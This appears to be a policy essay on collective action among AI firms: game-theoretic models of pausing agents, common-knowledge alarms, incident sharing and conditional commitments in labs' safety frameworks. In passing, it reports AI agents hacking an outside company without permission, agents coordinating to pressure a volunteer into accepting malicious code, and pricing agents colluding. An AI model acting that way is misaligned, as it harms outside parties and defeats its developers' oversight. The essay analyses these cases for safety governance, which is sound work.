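OpenAI's pause also did not depend on its competitors, because no rival would take over its agents' attack on Hugging Face if it stopped an evaluation. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta reported that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. But if each company's tests go wrong separately, these risks are roughly additive, and each company can remove its own share.

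Each company controls its own test agents, but no single company sets the pace of the whole industry. That pace was what concerned employees of leading AI companies at the time. More than 1,200 of them signed a petition for an international way to slow development and said that competition prevents any one lab from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

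### What is left of premise 2

If agents from five developers had carried out the same attack over the same message board, OpenAI could have stopped only its own agents, and the incident would have looked more like the marketplace example. Interaction between agents creates a collective action problem only when control is divided and no single party, such as the operator of the service hosting the board, has enough control to stop the agents on its own.

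No documented severe harm from AI agents yet fits the many-firm pattern that premise 2 describes. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, reviews three of the most prominent cases, each involving a single developer's models. One is the OpenAI incident. In another, agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate test runs at the UK AI Security Institute and tried to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. In the third, a hacking group split a spying campaign among Claude agents so that each part looked harmless. The Mythos 5 case comes closest to the pattern because the agents coordinated through public code repositories, where other developers' agents could in principle have joined them.

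The absence of such a case is only weak evidence against premise 2, since organisations still rarely connect their agents to one another. The pricing evidence counts against it more directly, at least for markets with two sellers. The premise could still hold in larger markets, because coordination in the experiments sometimes survived changes to several sellers, and nobody has yet tested what happens when just one of many firms withdraws from a group already coordinating. For fast failures that spread through many firms' agents, the premise still rests on models and expert judgement.

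## Why firms may fail to act together

The five firms may be able to stop a failure together even if firm A cannot stop it alone, but according to premise 3, they have reasons not to. Three problems could hold them back, including free-riding, which is the usual explanation. A's promise to pause affects each problem differently.

Suppose that slowing its own agents costs a firm 4 units, perhaps millions of dollars. The firms choose at the same time, each counts only its own gains and losses, and nobody can enforce a deal.

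### Free-riding

Suppose that slowing its agents costs a firm 4 but saves each of the five firms 2, including itself. This might happen if all the agents crowd the same online service, so that one firm's restraint makes the service faster for everyone. When one firm slows, the group saves 10 in total, but that firm saves only 2, so slowing leaves it 2 worse off whatever the others do. If all five firms slow, each ends up 6 better off than if none do, but a firm that carries on while the other four slow ends up 8 better off.

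In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson built a theory of groups around this problem. He argued that a member will provide a shared benefit alone if its own share of the gain is worth more than the cost. Here the cost is 40% of the group's gain, and each of five equal firms receives only 20%. A firm that received half of the gain would slow its agents even if nobody else did, and the others would benefit for free. Olson therefore expected the largest member of a small group to bear a disproportionate share of the cost.

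### Assurance

Now suppose that each firm will lose 10 unless at least three of the five slow their agents, as in the transmission-line example. If none of them slows, each loses 10. A firm that slowed alone would lose another 4 on top of the 10, so no firm has a reason to go first.

The outcome where exactly three firms slow is also stable. Each of the three loses 4 by slowing but would lose 10 if it stopped slowing. The other two lose nothing and have no reason to join, because three are enough.

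This is an *assurance problem*, in which each firm would act if it were confident that enough others would, but not otherwise. Firms can still free-ride, because two of the five can benefit without slowing down. If all five had to slow down, none could free-ride, and lack of confidence would be the only remaining obstacle.

A firm gains from slowing only if exactly two of the other four slow. Since it would spend 4 to save 10, the chance of that must be above 40% for slowing to be worthwhile. Suppose firm A cannot tell its rivals apart and gives each the same independent chance of slowing. The probability that exactly two slow is highest when each chance is one half, and even then it is only 37.5%. So A does not slow, however likely it thinks its rivals are to do so. To choose slowing, it would need some idea of which firms will slow.

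### Waiting for a volunteer

In other cases, one firm's response is enough to save all five from losing 10 each. Reid and colleagues describe an attacker who alters a tool in a public registry so that it passes malicious instructions to every agent that uses it. One good report might be enough for the registry's operator to remove the tool. But the firm that reports it may have to slow its own agents while it traces the problem, and admit that an attacker fooled those agents.

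If a firm knew that no other firm would act, it would accept a loss of 4 to avoid a loss of 10, but it would prefer another firm to act instead. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analysed this situation and linked it to the "diffusion of responsibility" that psychologists had found among bystanders. There are five stable outcomes, with a different firm acting in each, but the firms have no obvious way to choose among them.

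If they cannot coordinate, the standard prediction is that each firm acts with some probability, set so that acting and abstaining are equally good. Let *q* be the probability that a firm abstains. Acting costs 4. Abstaining costs 10 if the other four also abstain, which happens with probability *q*⁴. Therefore

10*q*⁴ = 4, so *q* = (4/10)^(1/4) ≈ 0.80

All five firms abstain with probability *q*⁵, or about 32%. With two firms, each abstains 40% of the time and both abstain 16% of the time. As the number of firms grows, the chance that no firm acts rises towards 40%.

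Each of the five firms loses 4 on average, the same as it would lose by always acting. The group therefore loses 20, although it would lose only 4 if a single firm acted. Diekmann found more generally that a player who chooses at random whether to act does no better on average than one who makes the most cautious choice.

### What one firm's promise changes

For each of the three problems, the table shows how a firm's position changes if it slows its agents instead of carrying on, depending on how many other firms slow.

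| Other firms slowing | None | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Assurance (three needed) | −4 | −4 | +6 | −4 | −4 |
| Volunteer (one needed) | +6 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

If everyone believes A's promise to slow its agents when the trigger fires, the promise saves each firm 2 in the free-riding case. But it gives no other firm a reason to follow, since every number in that row is negative.

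In the volunteer case, the promise solves the problem because the other four firms know who will act. Premise 2 is false here because one response is enough, but without the promise the harm could still happen while every firm waited. On average, firm A does no worse by promising than by choosing at random whether to act. It would still prefer a rival to make the promise, so firms may instead wait for each other to promise when they write their safety frameworks.

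In the assurance case, two promises might be enough, though one is not. If A and B both promise, only one more firm has to slow, and C, D and E face a volunteer problem among themselves. By the same calculation as before, all three abstain about 25% of the time. If nobody would have slowed otherwise, two believable promises therefore cut the chance of the loss from 100% to about 25%. This makes Premise 3 weaker against assurance problems than against free-riding.

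### Evidence from experiments

In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested whether groups would reach a joint target when missing it could cost everyone their money. Each member of a group of six received €40. In each of ten rounds, members could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, and the group needed €120 in total, an average of €20 per person. If the group succeeded, the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change and members kept whatever they had not contributed. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing that money, depending on the version of the game. Ten groups played each version.

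| Risk of loss after missing the target | Groups that reached it | Average kept if everyone gives €20 | Average kept if nobody gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

At 10%, players kept more money by ignoring the target, so missing it was not really a failure of cooperation. The result at 90% is more worrying because half of the groups missed the target, mostly by a small amount, even though reaching it was worth five times as much to a player as giving nothing.

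A later study, *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, repeated the 90% treatment and added groups whose members started with between €20 and €60. Poorer members gave a larger share of their money than richer ones, and *When Fairness Is Not Enough* also found that the poor contributed disproportionately. This is roughly the opposite of what Olson expected, since the richest members had the most to lose. A large AI firm may likewise fail to act even if it has the most at stake.

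Other versions were more encouraging. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, fear of crossing a known danger point made cooperation almost certain, but cooperation collapsed when players did not know where that point was. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players did better when they could exchange simple messages about their feelings and expectations. Communication did not change the behavior of committed free-riders, but it helped the more cooperative players keep cooperating after a poor start.

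Milinski later led experiments in which people cooperated less when they had to wait a few weeks for the reward for success, and even less when the benefit went to future generations, according to the Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection*. A firm that slows its agents takes the loss immediately and may never find out what it prevented.

The evidence on waiting for a volunteer does not fit the theory well. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, had people play the game once, in groups of between three and about 100. A higher cost reduced volunteering only in the smallest groups, and volunteering did not fall steadily as groups grew. The 32% figure is therefore better as an illustration of the problem than as a forecast.

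One explanation is that some people like to be the one who helps. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) gave $10 to everyone in a group except one unlucky member. Anyone could offer to give up a small sum so that the unlucky member also received most of the $10, and only one volunteer would have to pay. Depending on the treatment, between 15% and 36% of people volunteered at the first possible moment. Bergstrom and colleagues infer that these people wanted to do the good deed themselves.

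An AI developer founded with safety in mind might behave the same way, at least when the cost is modest. But when helping cost $4 instead of $1, about 40% of people refused even when nobody else could help.

None of these players were companies. Firms can take advice, negotiate for months and expect to meet again, which should help them cooperate. But Milinski's players knew the exact target and risk, and could see after each round what everyone had given. Firms may have none of that information when a trigger fires.

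### Competition over the pace of AI development

People often discuss these problems together with the race to build more powerful models, which Axios called a "classic prisoner's dilemma" when reporting on the 2026 petition for a slowdown. But a pause has different effects in the two cases. A developer that pauses in the race lowers the risk from its own models, whatever its rivals do. It avoids pausing because it could lose customers, staff and its place among the leaders. In the marketplace, A might lose very little by pausing but still not reduce the risk.

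How much a developer loses by slowing down also depends on what its rivals do. Suppose a pause benefits a developer by 2 units because accidents with its own models become less likely. The developer loses 4 units if it pauses alone but only 1 if everyone pauses, since nobody then gains ground. Compared with no pause, a joint pause leaves each developer 1 unit better off, and a lone pause leaves it 2 units worse off. If a developer could gain more than 1 unit by carrying on while the others pause, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If it could gain less, the race is an assurance problem, and believable promises might be enough to bring about a joint pause.

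Public statements do not show whether the companies face a prisoner's dilemma. According to Axios, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism in June 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that pacing development was "in everyone's interest". Both companies could sincerely want a joint pause even in a prisoner's dilemma, but they would then break it.

The race between AI companies may be less intense than it appears. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that competition over speed weakens companies' incentives to be careful only if being first brings a real advantage. Companies that come later can learn from the leader's research and face less uncertainty about the market and regulation. In some industries, these benefits seem to outweigh the advantages of going first. If the same is true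 of AI, developers would lose less by pausing than they fear.

For premise 3, the petition is therefore good evidence about the pace of development but not about purchasing agents. A firm probably would not lose its position in the industry because of an hour's halt in a marketplace. It might if the halt lasted several months, and the two problems would then occur together.

### Reasons to expect cooperation

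Askell and colleagues name five factors that make cooperation between AI companies more likely: trust, large shared gains from cooperating, small losses for a company that cooperates when others do not, small gains from taking advantage of others, and large shared losses if nobody cooperates. Some of these conditions hold for firms whose agents interact in a marketplace.

Olson thought that very large groups would fail to act together unless someone coerced or rewarded their members, because nobody notices whether any one member contributes. He thought the outcome could go either way in a middle-sized group, where members notice one another's behaviour but none can profitably act alone. The firms may be few in number, and a group of five fits that description. However, five developers might supply models to thousands of deployers, and often the deployers are the ones who have to act.

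Firms also deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose the five firms play the free-riding game many times, and each slows its agents as long as all the others have done so. A firm gains 6 each time it cooperates. If it cheats, it gains 8 once and nothing after that, because the others give up. Cheating pays only if the chance of another round is below 25%. So firms that expect frequent small failures have a strong reason to cooperate, while a rare catastrophe gives them much less of one. (Pricing agents can use the same logic to keep prices high.)

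Firms sustain this cooperation with a crude threat. If one firm cheats, the others punish it by speeding up their own agents, which brings the risk back. Irwin, in *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas*, recommends letting cooperators punish defectors while still cooperating themselves. In a marketplace, firms might refuse to trade with the cheat's agents.

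Firms can fail to act together even when all of them are exposed to the loss, as in the assurance and volunteer games, where every firm stands to lose 10.

Price collusion is different because customers benefit when firms fail to act together. One of Olson's examples of a shared benefit was a higher price for every firm in an industry. Firms in a competitive market usually fail to secure it because each gains by selling more. Pricing agents that keep prices high solve this collective action problem for the firms, at their customers' expense.

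Finally, concern for their reputations may not be enough to make firms act. Askell and colleagues note that customers can punish unsafe products only if they can recognise them, which is difficult with complex AI systems. Recognising them would be harder still if the harm came from five firms' agents at once.

Bergstrom and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of how much recognition helps. When helping cost $1, telling players that everyone in the room would learn who had paid to help raised the share who volunteered immediately from 22% to 36%. When helping cost $4, the share rose only from 15% to 19%, which could easily be chance. Recognition may persuade a firm to share an incident report, but it seems unlikely to make up for an expensive pause.

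### Ostrom's conditions

Groups sometimes solve these problems without a central authority. A review by Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum, summarised in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, lists community self-organisation as one of three types of solution to collective action problems in AI, alongside regulation and private markets. The best-known evidence for self-organisation comes from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who received the 2009 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics. She studied communities that had shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems for generations without ruining them.

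Ostrom found eight conditions that the lasting arrangements tended to meet:

1. It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people put in matches what they get out.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. Monitors watch the resource and its users, and answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious violations.
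6. Users can settle disputes cheaply and quickly.
7. The government lets them organise.
8. Large systems consist of smaller ones, each with its own rules.

A marketplace with an operator could meet several of these. The operator can decide which firms to admit, watch all of their agents, and provide a process for disputes. Reid and colleagues suggest quotas or prices for shared resources, and circuit breakers that slow agents before pausing them, which is close to Ostrom's graduated penalties. But these are proposals, and they depend on a company that may write the rules alone and may not answer to the firms that use its marketplace, which is closer to private rule than to self-government.

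The leading AI developers meet fewer of the conditions. They know who their main rivals are, although anyone can run an open model once its developer has released the weights. Each developer writes its own safety framework and can change it, as Anthropic did when it dropped its unilateral pause commitment. Its rivals have no agreed penalty to impose if it does. Competition law may also limit how far the developers can organise among themselves.

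Even the first condition fails on the open internet. Reid and colleagues cite an investigation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in which researchers found more than 1.5 million agents but could confirm only about 17,000 human owners. Where identities are this easy to create, an agent that breaks a rule can return under another name, so penalties have little effect.

Speed also makes it harder to act together in all of these settings. The communities Ostrom studied could watch a pasture decline over several seasons and adjust their rules, but firms facing a fast cascade would need to agree beforehand on who slows down first.

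## Knowing that the trigger has fired

Firms that have agreed on who slows down first still need to know when the trigger has fired. A developer can test its own model, but an interaction-level trigger depends on what several firms' agents are doing, and often no firm can see enough of that to tell. A firm that does find out also needs to know whether the others have.

### Who can see what

In the marketplace example, C's logs contain the pricing mistake that started the cascade, though C may not have looked for it. A's logs record only that the market price jumped and that A's agents adjusted, and they would look the same in a real shortage. The operator sees all five firms' bids move together but does not know why. Anyone who could compare C's logs with the operator's data would soon spot the problem.

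Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, call this distributed knowledge. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything the members know would know that fact, even if no member does. A monitor for an interaction-level trigger has to perform "fact discovery", which means turning distributed knowledge into something that at least one member knows.

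How hard it is to know that the trigger has fired depends on who governs the agents. An organisation that runs all of them has all their logs. In a marketplace with shared rules, the operator can map which agents influence which, and a common identity standard links each action to a firm. Reid and colleagues write that on the open internet no platform sits between the agents, so nobody can see the whole population. Volunteers could pool their data, or researchers could estimate the whole population from a sample, but these methods are at an early stage.

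Attribution also fails for agents that people host themselves. A log entry helps an investigator only if it reliably identifies the agent that produced it. Commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but no comparable body does so for self-hosted agents, and nobody can make the people who host them adopt a standard.

A count of agents can be misleading. Moltbook had 1.5 million agents but only 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each, according to *Hacking Moltbook*, in which the security company Wiz describes finding the site's database open to outsiders in January 2026. Anyone could register agents in bulk, and the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. Moltbook held the ownership records, so it could have seen this concentration when outsiders could not. But even its records could not reliably show who had done what,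 because the database exposed the agents' access tokens. As the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out, anyone with an agent's valid token could act as that agent.

A trigger that counts agents can be manipulated by registering more of them. Suppose a monitor fires when an error reaches half the agents in a marketplace, and the error has reached 600 of 1,000. If someone has registered an extra 1,000 idle agents, the affected share is only 30% and the monitor doesn't fire. Counting verified owners, or the value of their trades, would be harder to manipulate, but someone has to verify the owners.

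### Private warnings and public alarms

Suppose the operator does discover the danger, and only firms A and B are involved. If the costs are the same as in the assurance problem but both firms must slow down for it to work, a firm gains from slowing only if it thinks the other is more than 40% likely to slow too. A firm that has had no warning does not slow down.

The operator emails each firm privately, without mentioning the other. Both firms now know about the danger. But if A thinks there is only a 30% chance that B received a warning, A carries on. B reasons the same way, so neither firm acts.

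Next, the operator privately tells A that it has warned B. B still thinks A probably has no warning, so B carries on. A can work this out, and carries on too. If the operator then privately tells B that it has warned A, each firm knows that the other has a warning, but A does not know that B knows about A's. If A thinks B probably does not know, A still expects B to carry on, and so carries on too.

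An alarm that both firms hear, and that each can see the other hear, removes all these doubts. It makes the danger *common knowledge*, meaning that both firms know about it, both know that both know, and so on. If both firms then slow, neither has a reason to speed up again. But if neither slows, neither has a reason to start, since A gains nothing by slowing when it expects B to ignore the alarm. The alarm makes a joint response possible, and the firms could make it likely by promising beforehand to respond.

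A public alarm can matter even if everyone already knows the information in it. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with a puzzle about children who can see mud on one another's foreheads but not on their own. Suppose Alice and Bob are both muddy. Each knows that at least one child is muddy, but not whether they are muddy themselves. Their father then announces that at least one child is muddy, and asks whether either can prove that they are. Both say no. Alice now reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and would have said yes, so she must be muddy. Bob reaches the same conclusion about himself. If the father had told each child privately, neither could have worked it out.

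Halpern and Moses also proved that people cannot create common knowledge with messages that might not arrive, however many confirmations they send. Two generals who must never attack alone therefore cannot safely agree on a time by messenger. Firms are in a better position because A needs to be only 40% confident in B, so a conference call would probably be enough. For a failure that unfolds in minutes, the operator would need to have already set up an automatic alert to every firm.

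Some evidence suggests that people respond to public signals in this way. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) describes earlier studies in which people imagined being hunters who could catch large prey only together. They chose to cooperate more often after a public smoke signal than after a series of one-way messages. In one new experiment, people watched videos of two guards noticing a spill. When the guards were in full view of each other, 89.5% of viewers accepted that each could have beliefs about the other's beliefs to any depth. When each guard saw the spill from a hiding place, 17.5% still accepted this, although neither guard knew that the other had seen anything. A firm's safety team could make the same mistake by assuming that its rivals have understood a warning that only it has studied.

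### Who reports the problem

The operator may be unable to raise a useful alarm until a firm explains what went wrong. In the marketplace, only C can do that. All five firms would benefit from C's report, but only C would be embarrassed by it and perhaps face claims from firms that overpaid. Over many incidents, each firm does best if the others report their failures and it keeps quiet about its own. Firms can therefore free-ride on reporting, just as they can on slowing down.

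Reid and colleagues write that organisations discover incidents internally and systematically fail to share what they learn. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says that sharing quickly loses its value if firms fear it will lead to regulatory penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. The Forum is an industry body whose members would have to file any compulsory reports, so it has an interest in keeping reporting duties narrow, but firms do have this incentive not to share. The Forum recommends that voluntary sharing should not itself trigger a duty to report to a regulator, since firms would then share less.

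It also warns that tight deadlines can produce unreliable reports if they require a firm to have already found the root cause. This seems right for a regulator that wants to learn from an incident afterwards. During a cascade, though, an incomplete message from C that its bids may be wrong would be more useful than a full explanation the next day.

### What the Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers

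The main existing channel for sharing information between leading developers is a voluntary agreement that all of the Frontier Model Forum's member firms signed in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it is intended for major risks to national security and public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyber threats. The Forum piloted it among Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

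Shared information must fall into one of three categories:

- vulnerabilities and other flaws in frontier models, such as jailbreaks or inputs designed to make a model misbehave
- threats of unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, including information about likely attackers
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as hacking, weapons development or acting autonomously.

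Recipients may use the information only for safety and security purposes, such as testing models, improving safeguards and preparing incident response plans. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols.

None of the categories is specifically for failures between agents, although some of these failures would fit anyway. If an attacker hid instructions in a tool that many firms' agents use, members could share this as a vulnerability or a threat. OpenAI's agents hacked an outside company without permission, which seems to fall under capabilities of concern. The wrong price in the marketplace is harder to classify. C's misreading might count as a flaw in a model, but the cascade happened because four other firms'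 agents followed C's bid, and each of those models may have been working as intended. Pricing agents that drift into collusion fit the categories even less well.

The agreement also covers only a few large companies, while the logs that would reveal a cascade may belong to a small deployer or a marketplace operator. The Forum plans to bring in other frontier developers and to explore sharing with governments. With narrow categories, firms know what they may share, and the right specialists receive it. A new category for incidents between agents might keep these advantages if it were defined as clearly.

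### Known and uncertain danger points

Firms that share all their data may still disagree about how close they are to disaster. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested how much this uncertainty matters. As in the threshold game Milinski's team used, groups had to reach a joint target or lose money.

The 500 students played in groups of ten. Each could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and another ten at €1. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but everyone lost €15 if the group bought too few. Players first announced a nonbinding group target and a nonbinding personal pledge, and then decided once how many chips to buy. In one version, the group needed 150 chips. In the others, a computer drew the number at random from a known range after everyone had chosen. Ten groups played each version.

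| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least as many chips as they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With a range of 145 to 155, the other six groups still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. With 140 to 160, every group was certain to lose, although the average number of chips needed was the same.

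Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted a sharp change between these two versions. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the danger point is equally likely to be anywhere in a range *w* chips wide, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of losing €15 by 1/*w*, which is worth €15/*w* to the buyer. Buying it therefore makes sense only if

15/*w* > 0.95, or *w* < 15.8

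An extra chip is worth €1.50 to its buyer when the range is 10 chips wide, but only €0.75 when it is 20 wide. In the wider range, each player is better off letting others pay. Yet if each of the ten players had bought 16 chips, they would have been safe, and each would have ended €16 better off than if nobody had bought any.

Firms would usually get more than one chance to respond, and they might learn more as the danger approached. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested this with 40 groups of six people over ten rounds. Some groups knew that the target was $120. The rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and some of these received a warning halfway through that narrowed the range.

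Ninety percent of groups reached $120 when they knew it was the target, compared with 30% when they never learned more than the initial range. A late warning that narrowed the range to $84–$156 raised this to only 40%, but one that narrowed it to $108–$132 raised it to 70%. With ten groups in each condition, the difference between 30% and 70% could be due to chance, although the narrower warning clearly increased contributions in the second half. Only two of the ten groups that received the narrower warning gave the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety. A late warning can apparently restore some cooperation, but it has to be fairly precise.

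Players in these experiments at least knew how likely each possible danger point was, but firms facing a new kind of failure between agents probably would not. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that uncertainty about the danger point was particularly damaging when players also did not know these probabilities.

### How precise should a trigger be?

If a trigger fires at "signs of harmful coordination between agents", five firms could look at the same data and disagree about whether it had fired, and each would know that the others might disagree. Publishing the data would not create common knowledge that the promise now applied. A firm willing to slow down if two others did would have little idea whether those two would, so a vague trigger can weaken cooperation even among firms that want to cooperate. A trigger such as "half of the agents accept the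 wrong price within an hour" leaves much less room for disagreement, provided that somebody can identify the wrong price.

However, the danger point in the experiments was built into the game, whereas people choose where to put a trigger. With a precise trigger, firms know when their promises apply, but not where the danger begins. The trigger gives them a stronger reason to act only if they believe it is close to the danger point, or if breaking their promises has consequences of its own.

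A precise trigger can also be set at the wrong level. In the epidemic model of the marketplace, an error that each agent passes on to an average of 1.3 others eventually reaches about 42% of agents. A monitor set to fire at half would miss it, however much harm the error did. Lowering the threshold would catch more such errors but also produce more false alarms, and firms could learn to ignore it. The right threshold may also change over time. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its tests alongside a handful of other agents and six months later competes with dozens. A trigger calibrated in the smaller market could be badly out of date.

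*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* found that uncertainty about the danger point undermined cooperation, while uncertainty about the size of the loss did not. This suggests that the people who write triggers should spend more effort on finding the point at which a cascade becomes hard to stop than on estimating exactly how much loss it would cause. The expected loss still has to be large enough to justify the cost of responding.

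Letting the marketplace operator declare an emergency even when the monitor has not fired could reduce the risk from a wrong number. Even if the operator's judgement were vague, its announcement would be clear, and every firm would know that the others had heard it.

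## Commitments that depend on what competitors do

A firm may know that the trigger has fired and still not want to respond alone. It can make a *conditional commitment*, a promise to take a protective step if named competitors take a comparable one. The leading AI developers already consider their rivals' behaviour in their safety frameworks. Google and OpenAI may accept weaker safeguards if a rival is careless. Anthropic also promises to tighten its safeguards when its rivals are careful.

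### Anthropic's policy since version 3.0

Anthropic rewrote its framework for managing AI risk in February 2026 because of what it calls a collective action problem. Under the old policy, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, now argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic writes that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

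The new policy therefore has two lists of safeguards for each of four capability thresholds. Two thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems in a position to sabotage important work, and one concerns automated research. The first list contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals. The second contains what it thinks every leading developer should do, and Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow this list if its rivals don't.

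The lists differ a lot for automated research. Anthropic plans to complete ambitious security projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, and test its models' alignment systematically. Under the industry-wide list, developers would need a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not cause a catastrophe much more easily by using or stealing their models. This list would be easier to follow if everyone did so, because developers under a credible common regime would not have to guard against theft by one another.

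In Appendix A, Anthropic makes three promises that depend on what competitors do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated research threshold.

| Situation | Promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
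| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

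Neither promise to delay applies if Anthropic and a careful rival are equally advanced and a careless third developer is close behind. Anthropic would then have no clear lead, and not all of its competitors would be careful. Yet Anthropic gives this situation as its reason for the rewrite.

Anthropic does say it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover. When it released version 3.1 in April, Anthropic (2026) also clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. It must meet extra requirements if it goes ahead partly because competitors would create much of the risk anyway. If it judges the industry-wide risk high, it must describe how its safeguards compare with its competitors'. If the argument about competitors plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company,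 must both approve the decision.

The changelog lists no change to the three promises since February, but Anthropic has twice revised the automated research threshold that two of them depend on. A model now meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic can also declare the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause of the speedup.

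In November 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model did not seem to meet the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true. If Anthropic expects to have a highly capable model soon, its first promise could apply, but only if there is clear evidence that its competitors are further from having one.

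### Google's and OpenAI's clauses

In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, which covers Google DeepMind's models, Google also says that some of its safeguards would effectively protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". But it makes no promise that depends on others doing so. Google does consider rivals when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk of misuse. If similarly capable public models have few safeguards, it may conclude that releasing its own would add little risk. It may also accept its security for a model if it matches what others apply to similar models.

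OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a more explicit clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

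Whether OpenAI could meet the condition about overall risk depends on the kind of harm. If one unguarded model is enough to cause the harm, a second may add little risk, as in the stolen card numbers example. If the risks add up, every weakened model increases the overall risk, so a rival's carelessness is a poor justification for weakening another. Both companies' clauses can allow them to weaken safeguards when a rival is careless, but neither company has to match a rival that takes extra care.

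OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. When OpenAI rated its Astra model "critical" for hacking in September, it still linked to the 2025 framework, and no new version had appeared by early December. It is therefore unclear whether the new version will keep the clause about rivals or cover interacting agents.

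### The dispute over version 3

Defenders of Anthropic's rewrite say that unconditional promises to pause were unrealistic, and Karnofsky thinks they were never a good idea. Defenders also say that such promises distorted planning, because a company that must stop when a test shows danger has an incentive to put its effort into showing that the test reveals no danger.

Anthropic's record partly supports this. In 2024 it moved from testing every three months to every six, partly because the shorter interval made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. Two weeks before it published version 3.0, Anthropic reported that ruling out one of its research thresholds now required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". These examples show that a strict promise can be hard to apply, but not that Anthropic had to drop it. In 2024 it changed the schedule and kept its promise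 not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

Critics say that by dropping this promise, Anthropic gave up the policy's central restraint. It still promises to delay when it is clearly ahead or when its rivals are also being careful, but a delay hurts it least in those cases. The old promise mattered most in a close race, though a defender could reply that nobody would have believed it then.

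Karnofsky's 2024 escape clause was a compromise between these positions, since a promise stayed in force until an uncommitted rival came close to overtaking the company that made it. Under version 3, Anthropic's promises to delay apply only once it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it expects that it often will not have enough information to judge. OpenAI, by contrast, needs firm evidence before it may weaken its safeguards. OpenAI's rule seems the better default when information is poor, although it is also more expensive for the company.

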